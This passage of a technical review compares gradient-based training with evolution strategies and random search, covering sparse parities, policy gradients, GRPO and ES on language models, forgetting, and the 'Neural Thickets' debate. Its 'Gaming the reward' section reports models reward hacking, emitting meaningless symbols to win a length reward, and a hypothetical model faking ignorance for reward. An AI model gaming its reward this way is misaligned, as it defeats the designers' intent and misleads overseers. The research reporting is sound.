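The emulation works because a precise average over a small batch gives an exact count. In a batch of 100, the share of examples with some property is a multiple of 0.01, so a measurement with an error below 0.005 gives the exact number. The network can count how many examples start with 1, then how many start with 10, and so on, using a fresh batch each time. Once only one example in a batch fits the description, the remaining averages reveal its other bits. The network stores these bits in its weights, collects as many examples as it needs, and then runs the chosen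 algorithm on them, which for parity could be solving the equations.

The designer has to write that algorithm into the network's starting weights, and gradient descent then does little more than deliver the data. Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning works this way, and they say the result doesn't explain its success. Engineers also often train with only a few bits of precision, which makes the first result more relevant. The limits in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) similarly apply to noisy gradient descent on the average loss but not to SGD on one example at a time.

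SGD can also emulate any statistical-query learner, whatever the batch size. With coarse gradients, it can therefore learn the same classes of functions as evolution under quadratic loss. This equivalence holds only up to polynomial factors, so one search could take a million times as long as the other and still count as equally powerful.

### Sparse parities and hidden progress

If the secret subset contains only k of the n bits, there are roughly nᵏ possible subsets, a number that grows polynomially with n when k is fixed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on such problems, with up to 30 bits and subsets of two to four. With a suitable learning rate, every kind found the subset within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

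The timing doesn't fit a random search that finally gets lucky, though this looks like one. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and varied little between runs that shared them but saw different batches. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas random search would have sped up in proportion to the width.

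Barak and colleagues traced the progress to a small difference between the slopes for bits in the subset and the slopes for other bits. For a single neuron that starts with all its weights at 1 and is active when at least half of its inputs are +1, the slope for a bit's weight depends on how the neuron's activity correlates with the label times that bit. If the bit is in the subset, it cancels out of the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it isn't, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits, which correlates less with the neuron's activity.

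When the secret subset is four of 51 bits, the slopes are about 0.0011 in size for those four bits and 0.00007 for the others. About ten million examples are enough to tell the two sizes apart reliably, even though guessing only part of the subset would score no better than chance.

Repeated steps amplify this difference. In a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then very fast, as it was for three weights in a row near a saddle. Barak and colleagues proved that for large problems with k of at least 3, this network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time. They also found that in ordinary networks, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values while the error hardly changed. On larger problems, training time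 grew faster with n than the small cases had suggested.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) showed in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that a wider variety of starting neurons can partly make up for having fewer fresh examples. A handful of neurons can represent a known sparse parity, however many irrelevant bits there are. To discover an unknown parity of k out of n bits, the number of distinct neuron responses times the number of fresh examples must reach about n^(k−1), if we ignore constants and logarithms and assume positive starting weights. For a subset of three out of 100 bits, this product is 10,000, so 100 distinct responses would need about 100 examples and ten would need about 1,000. Below this threshold, different secret subsets can all produce a gradient reading of zero, and the analysis assumes that the network's first layer then does not change. A genetic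 algorithm that accepts ties would keep drifting, but without any direction from its scores.

### Hard targets without valleys

These limits can hold even when the search doesn't get trapped. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, a simplified model whose units multiply their inputs and pass the results up a tree. They proved that whenever such a network can represent the target, every imperfect setting of its parameters has a path that reaches a lower loss without ever going uphill. Yet the networks can represent parities, so gradient descent can't efficiently learn every target they can represent.

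Furman and colleagues suggest that extremely flat saddle points cause the difficulty. Near one such point for the parity of all n bits, moving a short distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about 10⁻³³ times that constant. A downhill path exists, but a search could take far too long to follow it. Furman and colleagues didn't show that training usually passes through this point.

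Hardness in these theorems is a worst-case property of a class of functions. No efficient search of this kind learns every parity, but a search could still reach a particular parity by happening to start at the right answer, and most targets that people care about could still be easy. The theorems also concern functions, not goals. Success is judged by outputs on a given distribution of inputs, so two systems that respond identically on those inputs count as equally good, even if they are directed at different things and would behave differently on other inputs.

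A hard target can become easy if there are rewards along the way. Valiant suggests that biological evolution is a series of stages, each with an evolvable target that earlier stages and the environment have brought within reach. Suppose the secret subset contains ten of 50 bits, so there are about ten billion possibilities. If the environment first rewards the parity of two of those bits, then of three, and so on, the search has to try at most 1,225 pairs and then at most 48 candidates for each further bit, which is fewer than 1,600 in total.

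The same idea helps gradient learning. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of three-bit parities in which each answer is one of the inputs to the next. Revealing the previous answer leaves only two unknown bits. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the input length, instead of its square, the growth expected from the conjectured limit for three-bit parities. In both cases, something outside the search has to reward or reveal the intermediate results.

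## Random trials inside gradient-based reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answer to every example. A gradient step can make that answer more likely even if the model would never have produced it, so training involves no trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers by random sampling, a scorer gives each one a reward, and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. The scorer can be as simple as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind combines gradient steps with something close to variation and selection. Many language models are trained in both ways.

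### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces the output y, and R(y) the reward for that output. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible outputs. Changing the parameters changes π but not R, so the gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this is an average over the model's own outputs:

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

This is the policy gradient, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions (here, the model). To estimate it, a computer samples outputs, finds ∇log π for each by backpropagation, multiplies each gradient by that output's reward, and averages the results. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the scorer can be a black box.

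Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of giving the right answer, and gives that answer with probability p. In supervised learning, the data supply the right answer and training raises log p, whose slope with respect to the parameter is 1 − p. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, that slope contributes only when the model gives the right answer, so the average slope is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the two slopes are 0.5 and 0.25. At p = 0.000001 they are almost 1 and about 0.000001. The expected reward is therefore nearly flat where the model almost never succeeds, although the supervised loss is steep there.

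### Varying the outputs or the weights

The evolution strategies (ES) estimator, E[R(θ + σε) ε]/σ, has the same form as the policy gradient estimator, because ε/σ is the gradient of the log-probability of drawing the perturbed parameters θ + σε. Salimans and colleagues describe both methods as ways of smoothing a score that may have no usable gradient, with policy gradients adding noise to the actions and ES adding it to the parameters.

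When a language model samples in action space, it makes a new random choice at every token, whereas a perturbation of its weights stays the same for the whole answer. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) had each perturbed copy always choose its most likely token, so all the variation came from the weights. They needed only 30 copies per step for models with billions of parameters.

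Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions if the reward depends only weakly on any single action. The variance of the ES estimate depends instead on the number of parameters. This favours ES for long tasks with a single reward at the end, provided that few directions in parameter space matter.

### A behaviour that appears once in a million outputs

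Suppose a model shows a useful behaviour in one output out of a million, and each update uses 10,000 samples. The chance that the behaviour appears at least once in an update is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of updates, it gets no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would have been. The same arithmetic applies whether the behaviour is a proof technique or a way of pursuing some goal.

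One appearance of a behaviour can make the next more likely. If each appearance doubles the odds of the behaviour, the average wait falls from 100 updates to 50, then 25, and the behaviour becomes common after about 200 updates. If each appearance raises the odds by only 10%, it becomes common after about 1,100 updates. Both figures assume that any prompt can bring out the behaviour and that updates between appearances don't make it rarer. If only one problem in the training set calls for the behaviour, and the model tries that problem eight times per pass through the data, the chance of the behaviour appearing is about eight in a million per pass.

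Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the same limitation. It samples several answers to each problem and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, its weight is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's weight is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, are the most likely to produce groups with no right answers. *POPE* (2026) adds that when success is this rare, training for longer or on more problems at once doesn't help.

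### Rewards for partial versions

A rare behaviour may consist of steps that are each fairly common. If it takes six steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, the whole sequence appears once in a million outputs. Rewarding each correct step, as with parities rewarded one bit at a time, lets the model learn the steps in turn, starting with one it already gets right in a tenth of samples.

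Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that, for a simplified language model, rewarding only the complete answer can make the number of trials needed grow exponentially with the answer's length. This can happen when the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) does little better than chance on a problem. If a checker instead approves or rejects each token as it is generated, the number of trials grows only in proportion to the length.

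Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the model could not have seen it. A model with 4 billion parameters initially solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000, so it may have been able to solve them very rarely. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then first rewarded the share of test cases passed, which led the model to a few complete solutions, and switched to the stricter reward. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit raised the share of test cases passed, but the model never found a complete solution.

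Partial credit can help even when the full behaviour isn't especially rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), rewarding intermediate steps raised the probability of a target solution from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, after rewarding only the complete solution had failed.

### Spillover from other updates

All of a network's behaviours share the same parameters, so an update that reinforces one behaviour can also make another more likely. Similarly, in the breeder's equation, selection on one trait also shifts the traits correlated with it.

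Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, demonstrated this with a small language model that had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, and both ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods designed for sparse rewards failed. Two of these methods credited intermediate steps according to whether continuing from them led to success, which at first never happened. However, training only on graphs with five branches of five nodes each produced a model that solved about 65% of the large graphs. Training on both sizes raised this to about 85%.

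The easier tasks have to exercise the skill that the harder task needs. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which failed on the large graphs. On graphs with very short branches, it learned to look the answer up. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that practice on matching colour patterns prepared the model for their target puzzles, but practice on numerical comparisons of similar difficulty did not.

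The size of the gaps between difficulty levels also affects how steadily training progresses. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a small transformer that learns to carry out increasingly long chains of operations. If each level is only slightly longer than the last, the gradient from the easier problems keeps training going until the harder ones start to produce rewards. Large gaps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden jumps in performance.

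Spillover also occurs in more realistic training. Before training a search agent, *KARL* (2026) removed every question that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained agent could still answer some of the removed questions.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured the share of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems that each model solved at least once in k attempts, with k as high as 1,024. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128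 attempts. The researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers and found that most were not lucky guesses.

In the paper's training runs, each update used 1,024 samples, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would have appeared in about 0.1% of updates. A base model that solves a problem within 1,024 attempts probably has a success rate of at least about one in a thousand on that problem. The results therefore suggest that training mostly amplified answers that were already about that common, as expected with this many samples per update. They don't show that training can't reach a much rarer answer through a series of easier problems.

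The base models' lead at high k means that training also made some correct answers rarer. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so reinforcing one output lowers the probability of others. If a model's success rate on a hard problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports these losses mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes them to an early stage of training, which samples and reinforces common but mediocre outputs while overlooking rare, better ones. In theory, the better outputs can recover later.

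Longer training seems to reverse some of the loss. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the rate of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell sharply during the first 160 steps and then rose slowly. Sun and colleagues cite the ProRL experiment, in which prolonged training let a model solve letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. However, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in bad cases good responses can keep getting rarer while the average reward rises, and that reaching a near-optimal result then takes exponentially many steps.

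### Results from 2026

On mathematics and physics, the latest results mostly support Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, which had already learned to reason at length. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang resampled or read the answers. The 20 models included a later version of ProRL, whose whole gain on physics at its training token limit came from finishing within that limit.

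The changes that produce such gains can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

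Two other experiments improved results in mathematics by changing the training method. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Adding 20 problems with a stronger model's solutions in each of three rounds raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models. The models learned from these solutions through supervised learning, which doesn't require them to find the solutions first. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed only the training objective and used no solutions from a stronger model. Its model solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that neither the base model nor the GRPO-trained one had solved.

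The evidence that training takes a model beyond what its base model can do is stronger for agents, which take many actions in sequence. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where they had to search once to learn what to search for next. The trained agent solved 81, including five that the base model missed, and the base model solved 77, including one that the trained agent missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time, so this result is weak on its own. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage, with trained agents beating the base models on four kinds of task at every number of attempts tested.

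A long sequence of ordinary actions can be extremely rare. If a task takes 20 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate per choice to 90%, perhaps through practice on shorter tasks, raises the overall success rate to about 12%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own, but it assigned the complete successful runs a far lower probability than the trained model did. This comparison covers only the exact text of each run, and the base model might reach the same result in different words.

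Given the same situation, a trained agent chose the better action in only 47% of cases on a programming task and 43% on a navigation game, but immediately after an error it did so in 67% and 66% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, leaving little time to recover from mistakes, the trained agents' advantage shrank and on some tasks disappeared.

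## What the two searches find when they train the same language model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and evolution strategies (ES) can train the same pretrained language model on the same task with the same reward, so researchers can compare the resulting models as well as their scores. GRPO varies the model's outputs, while ES varies its parameters and uses less memory because it needs no backward pass.

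### Scores on the same tasks

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and allowed every method the same number of puzzle evaluations. ES, with only 30 perturbed copies per step, reached the highest accuracy on all seven. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older gradient-based method. In most cases it matched their accuracy with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

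The largest relative difference was on the smallest model, which at first solved 0.1% of the puzzles. GRPO raised this to at most 0.5%, and ES raised it to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had too few good answers to learn from, while ES's random changes to the parameters may create copies of the model that succeed more often.

These results, which seem to show that ES can reach solutions that gradient-based training can't, also depend on how well the researchers ran GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two of the same models with Qiu's version of ES and a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows the Countdown results for these models and for a newer model from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*.

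| Model | Source | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | 75.1% | 74.5% |

For the Llama model, the two ES results are almost the same, but the second GRPO result is more than twice the first. Much of the original advantage of ES therefore probably came from the GRPO setup. On three other mathematics benchmarks, Abdi and colleagues found that ES and GRPO differed by about 4 points or less, usually in GRPO's favour.

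The Qwen3 experiment used 200 training examples for each of four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text. After 100 steps, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on Countdown and the yes-or-no questions, 3.6 points ahead on mathematics and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. ES was also more consistent across three runs on Countdown, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 4.9 for GRPO.

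### Gaming the reward

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the question was "Name one primary color" and the reference answer "Red", any three characters would earn full reward.

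GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the researchers applied no penalty, or only a weak one, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. A stronger penalty prevented it. ES earned similar rewards without a penalty, and the researchers saw no reward hacking in its runs.

They offer two explanations. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so it has many chances to find a single symbol that raises the reward, and it then reinforces that symbol. ES instead improves the average score (the smoothed objective) of many copies of the model with perturbed parameters. If an exploit works only at very precise parameter values, most copies fail to use it and the average is low.

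The second explanation applies only to fragile exploits, because smoothing does nothing to discourage a bad behaviour that survives small changes to the parameters. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used ES to train models to recognise whether they knew the answer to a question. They warn that a model rewarded only for accurate self-reports could earn that reward by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it doesn't know, so they also rewarded correct answers. The conciseness experiment had only four runs per setting on one task, so it is evidence that ES avoided one particular exploit, but not that it generally avoids gaming its reward.

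### A long walk in random directions

In the Qwen3 experiment, training on Countdown moved the parameter vector a distance of 87.3 from its original position with ES and 1.0 with GRPO. After all four tasks in turn, the distances were 173 and 1.8. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters within 0.00001 of their original values, while ES left 2–4% within that range.

A random walk explains nearly all of the distance that ES covers. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward, so in those directions the scores that weight the perturbations are unrelated to them. With N perturbations per step and a learning rate α, each parameter then changes by a random number with variance α²/N. These variances add up over T steps and d parameters:

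squared distance ≈ α²Td/N.

The experiment used α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion parameters. With these values, the formula gives a squared distance of about 7,500, or a distance of 87, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured. Four tasks take four times as many steps, which doubles the predicted distance to 173, and this also matches the measurement.

Very little of this movement helps the model learn. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that each ES step moves the model at most α along the gradient on average. Over 100 steps, this adds up to at most 0.075 out of a total distance of 87.

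The changes made by ES and GRPO were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001 (1 would mean the same direction). The ES path consists almost entirely of noise, and such a path will be nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. GRPO's path is more than ten times as long as the useful part of the ES path, so it presumably also includes many changes that matter little for the task. We therefore can't tell from the distance or the angle whether the two methods made the same useful change.

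Another test measured the accuracy of models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. Accuracy did not drop noticeably at any of these points and was sometimes higher than at either end. The two methods therefore seem to have ended up in the same basin, and this experiment gives no example of a valley that only one of them could cross.

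### Forgetting

Moving a model's weights in a direction that barely changes its score on one task can still change its scores on others. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark for common-sense sentence completion. Under ES, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

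The Qwen3 experiment showed a similar difference after the model had trained on four tasks in turn. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 77.5%. ES lowered this by 3.7 points and GRPO raised it by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. In a single repeat of the experiment with a Llama model, accuracy on Countdown, a task the model had already learned, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES while it learned the other three tasks. Under GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

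To find the cause, the researchers moved models by various distances along the ES direction, the GRPO direction and random directions. On the general tests, moving along the ES direction did about as much damage as moving the same distance in a random direction. Moving along the GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the model a much shorter distance. This suggests that ES damages other abilities mainly through its random walk rather than through what it learns about the task.

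If so, a lower learning rate with more steps should help. Progress is at most proportional to αT, while the random distance is proportional to α√(T/N). Halving the learning rate α and doubling the number of steps T would therefore allow the same progress and cut the random distance by about 30%, but it would take twice the compute.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disagree that large movements necessarily cause forgetting. They found that ES largely preserved other abilities under suitable training settings, and they attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. Both explanations could be partly right. Overfitting is plausible because Abdi and colleagues and the Qwen3 researchers used only 200 examples per task, but it doesn't explain why random directions do similar damage. Varying the training set size while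 holding the distance moved constant would help separate the two causes.

Ba and colleagues also found that ES's gains on its task come from a small share of the parameter changes, the largest ones. Similarly, when Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the changes, they got about 75% of the improvement in their measure of self-knowledge, and the smallest half added almost nothing. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible.

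However, a random walk would produce much of this pattern even if the useful changes were spread evenly through the network. Suppose each parameter's total change is a random number drawn from a bell curve plus a tiny useful shift. The largest 10% of the changes would contain about 44% of the useful movement, and the smallest half only about 7%, because a useful shift is more likely to end up in a large total change than in a small one. The first 44% of the useful movement could also produce more than 44% of the improvement if the score levels off during training.

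### One attempt or many

As the previous section described, reinforcement learning often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. Ba and colleagues tested whether ES has the same effect, giving ES and GRPO equal amounts of computation. They trained three models on grade-school mathematics and compared each with its base model on a range of tests. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO lowered both the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts and the share solved at least once in 32. ES raised both shares on average, but GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more.

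The results were similar for a fourth model, trained on harder mathematics. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained with ES solved more problems over many attempts than models trained with reinforcement learning.

Training on grade-school mathematics with GRPO sharply reduced the randomness of the model's token choices on a separate science test, while training with ES changed it little. Ba and colleagues also argue that variety among the perturbed copies helps. If one copy always solves a problem and another never does, one attempt from each will solve it, whereas two attempts by a single model that succeeds half the time will solve it only 75% of the time.

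This argument applies to the population, but ES ultimately produces a single model. Ba and colleagues prove that the advantage carries over to that model if copies with better scores also do better on the test problems and the updated model preserves enough of the copies' combined success rate. They do not prove that ordinary training always meets these conditions.

### Improving a model from copies that are all worse

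In the genetic algorithm described earlier, an offspring can replace its parent only if it scores at least as well. ES can improve a model without any such offspring. Dailey and colleagues used ES to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring every copy on all 800 training problems. At first, a substantial share of the 30 copies did better than the model they came from. Partway through the 500 steps, this share fell to zero, yet the model continued to improve.

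When a model has billions of parameters, all random perturbations have almost the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every perturbed copy's score by about the same amount. Suppose the original model solves 80% of the problems, curvature lowers each copy's score by 5 points, and the slope adds or subtracts up to 1 point. The copies then solve between 74% and 76%. ES subtracts the average score, which removes the loss they share. A copy that solves 76% therefore counts as better than average, and the model moves towards it even though that copy is worse than the original.

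The model itself avoids most of the loss because its step is much shorter than the copies' perturbations. The random parts of the 30 perturbations mostly cancel when ES averages them. In these runs α was 0.0005 and σ was 0.001, so a step was about one eleventh as long as a perturbation. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it was about 1/120 as large for a step as for a perturbation. The step could still go half as far along the gradient as a typical perturbation does.

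Dailey and colleagues also tried using only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal step. The model still improved, which confirms that the ranking of bad copies contains useful information. But it improved less than with the full average.

Using smaller perturbations might seem better, since some of the copies would then beat the original. When the researchers reduced σ to 0.00025 or 0.0001, this did happen, but training made much less progress. At very small scales the score is jagged, because tiny changes to the parameters flip individual answers from right to wrong in an irregular way. A perturbation has to be large enough for the overall slope to stand out from these irregularities, but small enough that differences in curvature don't hide it. For a simple curved landscape, the best compromise is

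σ = (2r² / sum of squared curvatures)^(1/4),

where r is the typical size of the irregularities.

With the same mutation scale, the genetic algorithm would stop improving once all its offspring were worse than the parent. It could continue only by waiting for a rare improvement or using smaller mutations, whose effects on the score are harder to distinguish from the irregularities. How far a search by random mutation gets can therefore depend greatly on whether it keeps the best offspring or averages all of them.

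For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, an ES step moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. A larger population reduces the sideways movement, but in the Sudoku experiment, increasing the population beyond about 30 copies hardly improved the gain per step. At that size, the sideways movement was already doing little harm.

It can do so little harm only if the landscape is flat in almost every direction. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that it is, and that a few sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement. This agrees with the effective-rank formula, in which flat directions barely slow random search. According to Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary from the company where some of the researchers work, fewer directions matter in larger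 models. Ba and colleagues likewise found that larger models needed smaller populations.

Liang and colleagues also noticed that under both ES and GRPO, the reward often rises, peaks and then declines if the training settings stay fixed. They explain that training quickly makes its gains in the sharply curved directions, while random movement in flatter directions builds up slowly and eventually outweighs those gains. If they are right, a falling reward late in training doesn't necessarily mean that the search has reached the limit of what the model can learn.

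### Single random jumps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often a single random change improves a pretrained model, with no further steps. They define the solution density as the probability that a perturbed copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here s is the score on a task, θ is the pretrained parameter vector, and ε is a random change to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the paper's measurements. If δ(0.05) is 0.01, for example, one random change in a hundred raises accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

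Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. Most small models were on a local peak, where random changes usually hurt, while large models had many better points nearby. A change that helped with one task often made the model worse at another, and this specialisation also increased with size.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes several thousand perturbed copies of the original model, scores each on a small set of examples, and keeps the best 50. All 50 copies answer each new question, and the most common answer is used. With equal training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most tests. But it uses 50 answers per question, whereas the usual PPO and GRPO models in the comparison gave one. The other methods also improved when the researchers took the most common of several answers, and RandOpt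 did much worse when it kept only its best copy.

Some of RandOpt's gains came from formatting. On grade-school mathematics, it raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7%. On 12.3% of the test problems, RandOpt found the right answer where the original model had been wrong. On another 19.0%, the original model had solved the problem but written its answer in a format that the automatic checker rejected.

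RandOpt needs a pretrained model. It scored close to zero on untrained networks of every size, and it also failed to improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, random perturbations produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. In an untrained network, the same perturbations had almost no effect on the shape of the output. A network trained only on straight lines already made nearly perfect predictions, which left almost no room for improvement.

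Nearby improvements also seem to run out. Dailey and colleagues found, using the same size of perturbation on Countdown, that many perturbed copies beat the original model at the start of training, but that perturbations consistently lowered the score after 100 training steps. Single jumps can find the early gains, but further gains apparently require a search that builds on its previous steps. Gan and Isola also found that extra guesses brought diminishing returns.

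In an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues questioned whether these results reveal much about the model's parameters. They reproduced the gains, then left the parameters unchanged and instead perturbed the logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. For each variant, they gave every token in the vocabulary a random bonus or penalty that stayed the same for every question. A bonus of 0.5, for example, multiplies a token's odds by about 1.65. They then selected the best 50 variants and took a vote, as before.

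The table compares results for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. It also includes ordinary voting, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times with some randomness.

| Task | Original model | Perturbed parameters | Perturbed logits | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
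| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

The logit method used 1,000 random guesses here and the parameter method used 5,000. When both used 5,000, their results did not differ statistically significantly on 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better on three of the other six.

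Ordinary voting does almost as well for this model, so most of the gain seems to come from producing varied answers and taking the most common one. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose random answers are less reliable. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at most 34.3% on Countdown with ordinary voting and 37.4% with selected perturbations of its parameters.

Small changes to the parameters also act largely through the logits. Dufour and colleagues calculated how each perturbation would shift the logits if its effect were linear. These estimates predicted about 90% of the cases in which the perturbed model chose a different token. Many of Gan and Isola's specialists may therefore be the same model with slightly different preferences among tokens, rather than models with new skills.

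The reply doesn't dispute that random perturbations can produce large gains, and Dufour and colleagues say useful structure could still exist near the pretrained parameters. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. A fixed bonus for each token could be stored in the network as an extra parameter, so in that sense better settings do exist nearby. But they may be common because so little has to change to reach them.

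### The same score and different behaviour

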